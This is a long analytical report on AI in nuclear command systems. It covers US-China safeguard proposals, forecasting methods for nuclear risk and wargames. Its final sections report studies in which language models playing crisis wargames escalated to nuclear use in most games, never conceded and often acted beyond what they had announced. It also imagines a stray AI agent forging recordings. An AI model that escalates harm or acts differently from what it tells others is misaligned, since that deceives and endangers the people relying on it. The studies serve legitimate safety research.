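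Experts in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 published proposals for this problem in September 2026. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants the United States and China to let only humans authorise AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

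Sisson's rule would still permit a cyberattack on nuclear command if a person ordered it. In his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper from the same dialogue, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl suggests that both countries pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3 at all. This would make attacks rarer and attribution easier, since a government that believed the pledge would look harder for other culprits. He also wants both sides to verify messages on official channels, so that nobody can fake a call from the other capital.

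The paper divides a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. It lists technical failures and government decisions as possible causes, but not the actions of third parties. In another reply, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua fills this gap by classifying risks according to who starts them, including non-state actors.

A hotline would help only if the caller's account provided some evidence of what happened. A government that had ordered the attack would deny it, and so would an innocent one, so a denial is almost no evidence either way. An admission is stronger evidence. Suppose the rival reports that one of its agents had escaped, and would say this half the time if it were true and a tenth of the time as a cover story. In the example, the probability of an accident rises from 16 to 57 percent. A record of honest reports in peacetime would raise it further.

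The call might also go unanswered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023, and that officials may wait days for the leadership to settle on a response. A hotline is therefore poorly suited to a missile warning but could work for a cyber intrusion that lasts a week.

The channel for AI incidents that Bessent and He Lifeng discussed became an agreed plan in September. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. She stresses that it is not arms control, because it restrains neither side and has no means of verification. The channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert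 Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Until they do, a government might not know that one of its companies' agents was responsible for an incident.

### Why more actors may not mean less stability

The arms-race argument assumes that governments want to match their rivals' combined forces, but for most of the nuclear age China didn't. It relied on a few hundred warheads to deter rivals with thousands, an approach known as asymmetric deterrence, which doesn't require matching their numbers.

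A third state can also restrain an attacker. If the United States used 640 warheads on Chinese silos, it would have 1,130 of its 1,770 deployed warheads left to face Russia. That should make a first strike on China less attractive, but a two-player model leaves out this effect.

Other evidence concerns how leaders and armed forces behave. The number of nuclear-armed states grew from two in 1949 to nine without a nuclear war, and the 2025 India-Pakistan conflict ended within days. AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to delegate, and notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. Perry World House thinks armed forces absorb AI slowly enough that agreements made now would stay relevant for years.

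These points are persuasive about arms races among the smaller powers, and the growth figures for India and Pakistan are consistent with them. They are weaker for the three largest arsenals, now that China is expanding its once modest force. They also provide little reassurance about crises. A leader who would never delegate a launch can still believe a forged recording, and a state with few warheads has the most to fear from mistakenly believing that an adversary is trying to find them.

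### Mapping one crisis

A forecaster can handle this many actors by listing what each can see, what it can do and what it might misread, and then tracing the links between pairs of actors. The table does this for an invented crisis in 2027, in which India bombs Pakistani air bases after a terrorist attack and a forged recording announces a Pakistani nuclear alert.

| Actor | Can see | Can do | Might misread |
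|---|---|---|---|
| India | Pakistani airfields, some launcher movements | Strike again, disperse its missiles | The recording as a real alert; a network failure as a Chinese attack |
| Pakistan | Indian aircraft, perhaps Chinese intelligence | Retaliate, disperse its launchers | A strike on a shared base as the start of a disarming strike |
| China | Indian missile movements | Help Pakistan, raise its own readiness | Missiles dispersed against Pakistan as a threat to China |
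| United States | Launches and dispersals in all three countries | Mediate, raise its own readiness | Chinese readiness as preparation against American forces |
| Satellite company | Its customers' use of the service | Limit service to either side | The risk of nuclear war |
| Unknown group or stray AI agent | Public information, any network it has entered | Forge recordings, disrupt networks | How others will react |

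This crisis could spread from South Asia to the United States and China in two ways. In the first, India disperses its longer-range missiles (50 percent), China visibly raises its readiness in response (10 percent), and the United States raises its own (20 percent). Multiplying these invented probabilities gives 1 percent. In the second, an intruder disrupts an Indian command network (10 percent), India blames China (30 percent), China raises its readiness (30 percent), and the United States does the same (20 percent). Multiplying these probabilities, also invented, gives about 0.2 percent.

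With these numbers, ordinary missile movements create about five times as much risk as false attribution. The ranking depends heavily on the chance of an intrusion, and at 50 percent the two paths would be about equally risky. Both end with Washington interpreting a Chinese alert, so a call from Beijing that halved the chance of an American response would halve the risk on both. The AI incident channel would suit the intrusion path. On the missile path, Beijing would have to use the existing military hotline, and Freeman's evidence suggests that it might not call in time.

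## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

The probabilities in the Indian crisis above were invented. A planner who needs better ones can ask people for estimates and combine them, a method called judgmental forecasting. Governments already do this in some form. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that there was a 50 percent chance Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled his troops around Kherson. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) reports that fear of this outcome apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. The Russian army withdrew before Ukraine could encircle it, so nobody can check whether 50 percent was a good estimate.

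### From a panel to a number

An organiser chooses a panel, splits the event into conditional steps, collects estimates in private, lets the panel discuss and revise them, and then combines the results, and each stage can distort the final probability.

A panel's forecasts are limited by what its members know. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) emailed 514 people for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, then the largest survey of nuclear specialists. Experts needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. To avoid recruiting a single school of thought, the researchers asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. 110 experts and 41 superforecasters took part. A quarter of the experts were born in the United States and 15 percent in Pakistan. Very few came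 from Russia, China or the Koreas, partly because the survey was only in English, so most of its judgements about Moscow and Beijing come from outsiders.

Splitting the event into steps lets the panel use whatever historical record exists. Several crises have led to nuclear alerts, so forecasters can use those cases to estimate the chance of another alert. For later steps, such as a reply to a nuclear strike, they have to rely on judgement alone.

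People who hear a colleague's number tend to shift their own estimates towards it. Kwong and colleagues therefore had participants write their estimates by hand and then, without revealing any figures, discuss how a crisis might escalate. Participants could change their answers until they handed them in.

Discussion changes minds less than one might hope. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued about threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views. Discussion is more useful for finding out that people have answered different questions. In Kwong and colleagues' workshops, nuclear specialists expected a war to unfold quickly, while forecasters expected it to take longer and said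 they would have given lower probabilities if the question had set a one-year limit. Some people may also change their estimates after a discussion to conform, so an organiser should record each person's estimate before and after, with the reason for any change.

### Combining the answers

Suppose seven forecasters put the chance of some nuclear event at 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 30 percent. The median is the middle answer, the mean is the sum of the answers divided by seven, and the geometric mean is the seventh root of their product.

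| Set of answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original seven | 1% | 5.5% | 0.76% |
| Highest answer changes from 30% to 10% | 1% | 2.7% | 0.65% |
| Lowest answer changes from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 1% | 5.5% | 0.39% |

The mean depends mostly on the most worried forecaster and very little on the least worried. The geometric mean gives equal weight to a tenfold difference at either end, but a single zero makes the result zero. Two of the 110 experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a zero for nuclear catastrophe, so the geometric mean would have been zero regardless of the other 108 answers. The researchers reported the median because it is simple, resists outliers and, in their earlier work, never gave the highest or lowest result of several methods.

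How a planner should combine the forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If each of the seven is equally likely to be the one who understands the danger, the mean is right, because there is a one in seven chance that the risk is 30 percent. If all seven have the same information and make random errors, the median or geometric mean is better.

Tetlock and colleagues point out that simple averaging works when disagreement is mostly noise, but that forecasts based on different information need a method that combines that information. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10 percent, and three analysts each have an independent piece of evidence that triples the odds. Each analyst would estimate 25 percent, so any average of their estimates would also be 25 percent. But together the evidence multiplies the odds by 27, which makes the probability 75 percent. If all three had read the same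 report, 25 percent would be correct. Outside experts on nuclear command mostly share the same public sources, so averaging their forecasts is reasonable. A panel that also included officials who had seen classified test results would need a method that combines the members' information.

### A nuclear catastrophe by 2045

Williams and colleagues ran their two-part survey for the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network between March and August 2024. They defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents with nuclear weapons that kill more than 10 million people within five years. Participants spent a median of nine hours on the survey and gave written reasons for their forecasts.

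The two medians quoted earlier, 5 percent for the experts and 1 percent for the superforecasters, equal about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half of the experts ranging from 1 to 18.5 percent and the middle half of the superforecasters from 0.15 to 2.3 percent. The median among 401 members of the public was 10 percent. Worried participants cited conflicts between nuclear powers, proliferation, new military technology and the weakening of arms control. Others replied that deterrence had held since 1945, and that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at cities.

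The participants also estimated how likely various events were before 2030, and how their forecast of catastrophe would change if each one happened.

| Event before 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: risk of catastrophe multiplied by | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, not a test | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Inadvertent detonation, after a mistaken belief in an attack | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
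| Accidental detonation | 1% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |
| Over 500 deaths in a year in Russian-American fighting | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |

The row on inadvertent detonation matters most for AI in warning systems. The experts' figure comes to about 0.2 percent a year, 13 times the superforecasters' figure. The experts' figure is close to the total of the small fault tree in the section on accidents, but the tree's middle inputs were invented, so the match means little. The two groups agreed on how much worse such an event would make things, and almost all of their disagreement was about how likely it was.

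The median participant would not change the forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, although the theory of crisis stability implies that this should tempt an enemy to strike first. Some participants may have doubted that detection would improve enough by 2030 to threaten a country's ability to retaliate, and others may put less weight on the theory.

AI came up in the second part, on policies, where participants considered a package in which the five recognised nuclear powers would jointly write a framework for assessing the risks of AI in NC3 and stop using high-risk models there. They also judged five other general policies, including a secure network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and "failsafe reviews", in which each government looks for ways its own weapons could be used by mistake.

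| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| AI risk framework and moratorium | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
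| Treaty against making more fissile material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six | 50% | 42% | | |

Participants ranked nine policies, three of them specific to a region, by how much they wanted each one. Among the other six, the experts placed the AI package fourth, behind the network, the failsafe reviews and the test ban. When they ranked the policies by where they would like $500 million of funding to go, it rose to third, almost level with the failsafe reviews. No participant thought the AI package would raise the risk, but 8 percent of experts and 11 percent of superforecasters thought that ending the president's sole authority would, mainly by slowing an American response.

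These answers give only an indirect estimate of how much danger the panel attributed to AI, and it would have been better to ask directly. If the package worked only by keeping dangerous models out, and did so completely, the median expert would attribute about a fifth of the risk to such models, and the median superforecaster about a fourteenth. The actual shares could be higher if panelists expected the moratorium to miss some dangerous models, or lower if they expected talks among the five powers to help in other ways.

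Alexander Sorg presented an article version with the same two medians at Harvard in October 2025. *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (Harvard Kennedy School, 2025) stresses in its abstract that participants gave relatively little importance to two much-discussed ideas, a no-first-use policy and ending sole authority.

### Carnegie's escalation ladder

A single number for 2045 doesn't show where a crisis could be stopped. Kwong and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, split the event into much smaller parts. In 2024 they held three one-day workshops of 12 to 14 people each, on North Korea in Washington, on Russia in London and on China at Stanford. The 36 experts included nuclear and country specialists, expert forecasters and a few psychologists.

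Before each workshop, participants received four one-page scenarios, each describing a crisis in 2029 that had already killed 25 people. In one, the United States prepares to store nuclear warheads in South Korea, and North Korea fires at allied aircraft. An allied strike then kills 12 North Korean soldiers, and North Korean missiles kill 13 South Korean and American troops at an air base. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Escalation Workshop* (2025) contains all the scenarios, which anyone may reuse for noncommercial purposes.

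| Threshold | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The opening crisis, with 25 dead |
| 1 | Another 100 deaths |
| 2 | The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States uses a nuclear weapon |
| 5 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state |

Each participant had to give five estimates per crisis, one for the chance of moving from each threshold to the next. They could also estimate the chance of any of ten jumps that skip a threshold, such as one from an alert straight to an attack on a US state. Nuclear use covered any detonation outside the user's own territory, even a test over the sea. Participants generally thought a test or demonstration was the most likely way to cross threshold 3.

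Participants' estimates of an attack on a US state differed by many orders of magnitude, even after excluding the highest and lowest 15 percent of answers. For one crisis with China, the full range covered twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis started anew every second, an all-out nuclear war would be expected after about 11 seconds by one participant's estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Spread evenly over five steps, the first estimate works out to about a 62 percent chance at each step and the second to about 0.006 percent. Because the estimates varied so much, Kwong and colleagues could not say whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with Russia or China.

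The participants also disagreed about which of the sixteen routes from threshold 0 to threshold 5 an all-out war would follow. In discussion, most participants stressed how hard it was to know how a crisis would unfold, but their numbers implied, on average, a 70 to 75 percent chance that an all-out war would follow the route they thought most likely. They differed on which route that was, with between five and eight different favourites for every crisis. In one North Korean crisis, a participant was 99.999 percent sure that any all-out war would come in a single jump from the opening crisis, while another was certain that it would pass through every threshold in turn.

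Participants agreed more about what would follow the first nuclear use. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war would most probably end with regional use by the adversary, less probably with American use, and least probably with a strike on a US state. They disagreed about whether the original quarrel would still matter by then. In 18 of the 39 sets of answers (two people attended more than one workshop), the view of whether escalation could be controlled was the same in all four crises, while in the other 21 it varied with the crisis.

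To find where prevention would help most, Kwong and colleagues calculated how much a 1 percent cut in the probability of each step would reduce the chance of a strike on a US state. Cuts to the last three steps had the largest effect, but participants struggled to think of practical ways to make those steps less likely. A nuclear alert early in a crisis looked like a more promising target. The estimates implied a 40 to 45 percent chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by the time an adversary alerted its forces. Analysts also understand this step better than the later ones because governments have alerted their forces several times before.

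This calculation treats the alert as a cause of what follows. But governments may also go on alert because they are afraid, or to protect bombers and mobile launchers. A government that gave up the option might feel more pressure to fire early. Stopping the alert would then achieve less than calculated. It would be safer to address the reasons for alerting, such as a government's belief that an enemy's software has found its missiles.

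Kwong and colleagues report that some participants in the pilot still struggled with conditional probabilities after practising them, and that making the ten jumps optional may have pushed people towards the step-by-step route. They also regret using a different rival at each workshop, because they can't tell whether differences between the workshops came from the rivals or the participants. A repeat should put the same four crises to all three groups.

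### What multiplication does to small numbers

Much of the spread comes from multiplying probabilities. If each of the five steps has a 10 percent chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. At 1 percent for each step, it is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. Two analysts who differ tenfold at each step therefore differ 100,000-fold in their final estimates, although neither gave an outlandish answer to any single question.

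Small changes multiply in the same way. If AI raised the chance of each step by a fifth, from 10 to 12 percent, the total would be about 2.5 times (1.2⁵) as high, rising from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 40,000. The ratio would be the same if each step started at 1 percent. If AI lowered the chance of each step by a fifth, the total would fall by about two-thirds.

Two analysts who disagree sharply about the level of risk can still agree about how much AI changes it, so it is better to ask for the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it than for the level.

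The factor of 2.5 applies only to a crisis that passes through every step. A false warning that caused a launch straight from an alert would skip two thresholds, and making that single jump a fifth more likely would raise the risk of a launch by that route by only a fifth. The Carnegie participants could leave out this jump, but a panel on AI has to estimate its probability because false warnings are among the most likely ways for AI to do harm.

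### Asking what AI changes

A panel can estimate AI's effect as the difference between two conditional forecasts, one with the software and one without it. The condition should be defined as carefully as the event being forecast. "More AI in nuclear command" is too vague, but "a machine-learning model merges infrared and radar data in the American warning system by the end of 2028" would work if the organiser tells the panel to assume it is true.

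Say the event is a Chinese nuclear alert in a crisis with the United States before 2032. A forecaster gives it 20 percent if the software is in place and 14 percent if it isn't, and thinks the two conditions equally likely. The overall forecast has to be the weighted average:

P(alert) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 14% = 17%

A forecaster who had earlier given 25 percent for the event as a whole has made a mistake, because the overall probability must lie between the two conditional probabilities. Williams and colleagues had to discard at least one forecast from 50 of their 151 participants, mostly for incoherence of this kind. The discarded forecasts made up fewer than 5 percent of the total. Software can catch the error while the forecaster is still answering.

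The six-point difference may not all be due to AI. A government may hurry machine learning into its warning system because relations with China are bad, and bad relations also make alerts more likely. To isolate the effect of AI, the forecaster needs a second question in which something unrelated to the risk of an alert, such as a contract dispute, determines whether the software is installed. If the answers are now 17 and 15 percent, AI accounts for two points and the other four reflect the conditions that lead a government to adopt it. Williams and colleagues made this distinction in their survey. They asked participants to count only the causal effect of a policy, but the multipliers for events such as an invasion of Taiwan include everything the event would reveal about the world.

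A panel can then apply the method to each step of the ladder. These figures are invented.

| Step | Without the software | With it | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis to 100 more deaths | 30% | 30% | None |
| 100 deaths to adversary alert | 20% | 26% | Fear that software has found the launchers |
| Alert to regional nuclear use | 5% | 6% | Less time to decide |
| Regional use to US nuclear use | 20% | 18% | Better information about what was hit |
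| US use to attack on a US state | 25% | 25% | None |
| Jump from alert to attack on a US state | 0.1% | 0.2% | False warnings that look convincing |

Going step by step, the chance of an attack on a US state rises from 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 4,700, or by 40 percent. With the jump included, it rises from 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 2,700, or by 75 percent. The jump is the smallest number in the table, but it accounts for more than half of this larger increase. The panel can also use the table to locate disagreements, because somebody who thinks AI would make nuclear war less likely has to say which row is wrong.

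The organiser should calculate the ratio of each forecaster's probabilities in the two worlds, then take the median of those ratios. Separate medians for the two worlds can come from different forecasters, and they will often be equal if the panel rounds to whole percentages.

### How much the numbers are worth

Forecasters normally improve by seeing when they were wrong, but they learn little when a nuclear attack doesn't happen. For example, a 2005 survey of 79 specialists put the chance of an attack within ten years at 20 percent, and none occurred.

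Forecasters with good records on other subjects can still disagree widely about nuclear risk. In March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London. Their answers ran from 0.02 percent down to 0.000000005 percent, a factor of four million. Kwong and colleagues praise a critique of that forecast by Peter Scoblic of New America, an American think tank. Apart from the short historical record, one difficulty is that even a forecaster who claims to start from ignorance has to decide how to list the outcomes. If the list says a nuclear war in Ukraine either stays contained or spreads, equal chances give a 50 percent probability of spreading. If it has four kinds of containment and one of spreading, the probability of spreading falls to 20 percent.

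Splitting the forecast into conditional steps is useful because some steps have better evidence than others. NATO and Russia have a long history of confrontation without direct combat, so a forecaster has some basis for estimating the chance of a conventional war between them. This does not help with the steps after the first nuclear explosion.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved from the 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters argued for four months. The two groups were almost equally accurate, and accuracy on those questions had no consistent relation to people's views on long-term risks. These results therefore give no clear reason to trust the superforecasters' 1 percent over the experts' 5 percent. The tournament did support combining answers, because the median forecast was about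 one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. However, extending the current trend did at least as well.

As a substitute for feedback, Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict the median expert's answers. The third of experts who were least accurate at predicting the group's forecast of catastrophe gave a median forecast of 25 percent, against 2 percent for the most accurate third. The most alarmed experts may have poor judgement, or people with unusual views may just expect others to share them.

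The evidence on long-range accuracy is limited but somewhat encouraging. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. On the spread of nuclear weapons, over horizons of 5 to 25 years, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. The specialists also beat a rule that was given the actual frequency of such changes in advance. On changes to national borders, the two groups scored about the same, with 0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for others.

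These results come from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, most of whom spent about an hour on the proliferation questions, and only three countries changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if a nuclear war had happened. Expertise can help forecast a slow process, such as building a bomb, decades ahead. Adoption of AI in NC3 may be similarly slow, but a decision to fire in a crisis is made quickly.

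Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI did so in July 2025. The same people overestimated how quickly another technology would be put to use. They expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, but the machines removed 0.01 million. A panel on AI in nuclear command could make both errors, underestimating the software and overestimating how quickly the military will install it. The organiser should ask separately about the software's abilities and the speed of installation.

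The easiest objection to answer is that numerical probabilities imply false precision. Kwong and colleagues want forecasters to round nuclear probabilities to one significant figure, or even to the nearest power of ten, and to show the spread. Using words instead of numbers is no safer. In 1961 the American joint chiefs put the chance of success in the Bay of Pigs invasion at 30 percent but told President Kennedy it was "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent.

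Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the answers may be too high or too low. Comparisons are more reliable than absolute probabilities. In Williams and colleagues' survey, experts and superforecasters differed fivefold on the risk of catastrophe but ranked the same three policies highest for funding, in the same order: the communications network, the failsafe reviews and the AI package. A planner can use that agreement to choose between measures, but deciding how much to spend on all of them still requires an estimate of the risk itself. For that, the planner should consider the experts' range of 1 to 18.5 percent as well as their median of 5 percent.

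## Running wargames with people and with language models

A wargame is a structured simulation of a conflict in which players make decisions and face the consequences. Armed forces use wargames to study nuclear war because nuclear-armed states have never fought one against each other. Players have to work out what the leaders on each side would be thinking, whereas a forecaster can give a 5 percent chance that an alert leads to nuclear use without doing so.

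### What a game can show

A wargame can reveal options and misreadings that planners might have missed. For example, a team playing China might move its missile launchers out of their bases to protect them, and the American team might take this for preparation to attack. The players can explain afterwards why they acted as they did. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that a game's value lies in how and why players decide, including which intelligence they ignore and whether working in a team makes them more aggressive. They therefore consider the discussion after the game essential.

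Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025), the game shocked its participants and helped shift US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

Proud Prophet does not show that a real war would certainly have turned nuclear. Designers choose a crisis dangerous enough to be worth playing, which leaves out the many disputes that diplomats settle early. League and Dawson (2026), who study deterrence at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, add in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games push players towards action in a way that reality does not. At best, the share of games that end in nuclear use estimates the chance of nuclear use given that crisis, those rules and those players. If that share were 30 percent, such a crisis had a 1 percent chance of occurring each year,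 and the players behaved as real leaders would, the annual risk from such crises would be 0.3 percent.

### Designing a game about AI

Games are better at comparing two situations. *Algorithmic Stability* describes a game that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They advised an invented country, so that their opinions of China or Russia would not decide the result. The organisers randomly split them into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group knew how much AI its nuclear-armed rival used.

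The rival followed a script and escalated no matter what the players did. Everyone therefore faced the same events, which made the groups comparable, but the game could not show whether restraint would have calmed the rival. Players chose from 24 responses, and nobody won or lost. A score would have given them a reason to take risks, and a real leader might not have that reason.

The crisis ran for three rounds, which suits decisions made over days. A game about launch on warning would have to give players only the few minutes a president would have. How much human suffering players see may also affect their decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by the scholar Emery that abstract, computer-assisted games produce more escalation because they hide the ethical consequences of conflict.

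Running enough games is the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose AI advice doubled the share of games ending in nuclear use from 10 to 20 percent. Researchers would need about 200 games with the advice and 200 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With four experts in each game, that is 1,600 experts.

### What experienced players did

In the first round of the CSIS game, players who knew how much AI the rival used and players who did not responded with about the same overall severity. In the third round, the rival attacked early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases with conventional weapons. The informed players answered with limited strikes, while the uninformed players chose a heavier conventional response. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

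CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. The evidence for this is weak, because comparing groups of about 15 will usually miss any difference smaller than 25 percent against 75 percent. The one significant result could also be due to chance, because CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups, and six comparisons have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant difference by luck. If the result is real, secrecy about military AI carries a risk, because an opponent who doesn't know what the software can do may attack more forcefully.

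*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a much larger series of games, with 580 players, about cyberattacks on nuclear command. Players who feared that their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but some turned to automation or gave launch authority to lower ranks. Players who were confident in their own cyber weapons posed the greater danger because they attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

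Other games have used AI as a player. National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an AI version of the US National Security Council with a human one in a Taiwan crisis game in December 2024. Each turn, the AI council produced a long list covering nearly every aspect of the crisis, including evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communications. The human council concentrated on the few decisions it thought most pressing. In November 2025 the same institute, at George Mason University, had NATO defence attachés play an Arctic crisis against a Russia run by off-the-shelf AI. National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports that the AI was too rational and gave too little weight to the psychology of Russia's leaders.

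None of these games compared players who had an AI adviser with similar players without one. Rautenbach wants governments to fund that experiment, repeated dozens or hundreds of times.

### Payne's tournament

Software can play hundreds of games in a few hours, so researchers have tried language models as players. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries, with the same model playing every country in a game. The models escalated in every scenario, according to Discover's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack*. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave a fictional US-China crisis to 107 national security experts and, separately, to language models. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their choices. Newer models have replaced the models in both studies, but few later studies have had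 people and models play the same game.

In the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (February 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totalling 329 turns, with six games between each pair of models and one by each model against itself. The two sides were invented superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

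The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, adapted from one that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Payne gave each action a number but showed them only the descriptions.

| Value | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to the starting positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
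| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signalling, forward deployment, a demonstration explosion, a direct threat |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use against a military target |
| 575 and 725 | A nuclear attack on a base in the enemy's homeland; several tactical strikes |
| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy cities; a final warning |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The opponent backed down after only about a quarter of nuclear moves.

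| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Games reaching 450 or more | Games reaching 850 or more | Games reaching 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but once a crisis turned nuclear it went further than announced in most cases. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, and it was the only model to choose strategic nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most depending on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it reached 450 in one of six appearances and lost to both rivals. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it reached 450 every time.

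Payne suggests that training for caution gives GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat can overcome. The change is too large to be due to chance, but the deadline may not be the only cause. The scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening briefings. One said the enemy might launch within hours and that hesitation meant annihilation, and another reminded the leader that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that his design cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. The best evidence for a deadline effect is that, according to Payne, GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike crisis, when nothing enforced the deadline.

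### What the 95 percent counts

Two easily confused results in this study both came to 95 percent. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to games in which both sides made nuclear signals. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* refers to the 20 of 21 games in which at least one side reached 450 or higher.

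The second figure may overstate how often anyone used a nuclear weapon, because the actions at 850 and 950 are threats. Payne notes three threats of strategic attack made when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three separate games and nobody went on to use one, then at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 17 of 21 games, or 81 percent.

Some of the escalation in Payne's games was accidental. Each time a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher, never a lower one. At 10 percent, two sides that each made ten such moves would have an 88 percent chance of at least one accident, and accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. Two of the three strategic wars came from this rule, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower action. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely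 to occur by accident* takes its title from this result.

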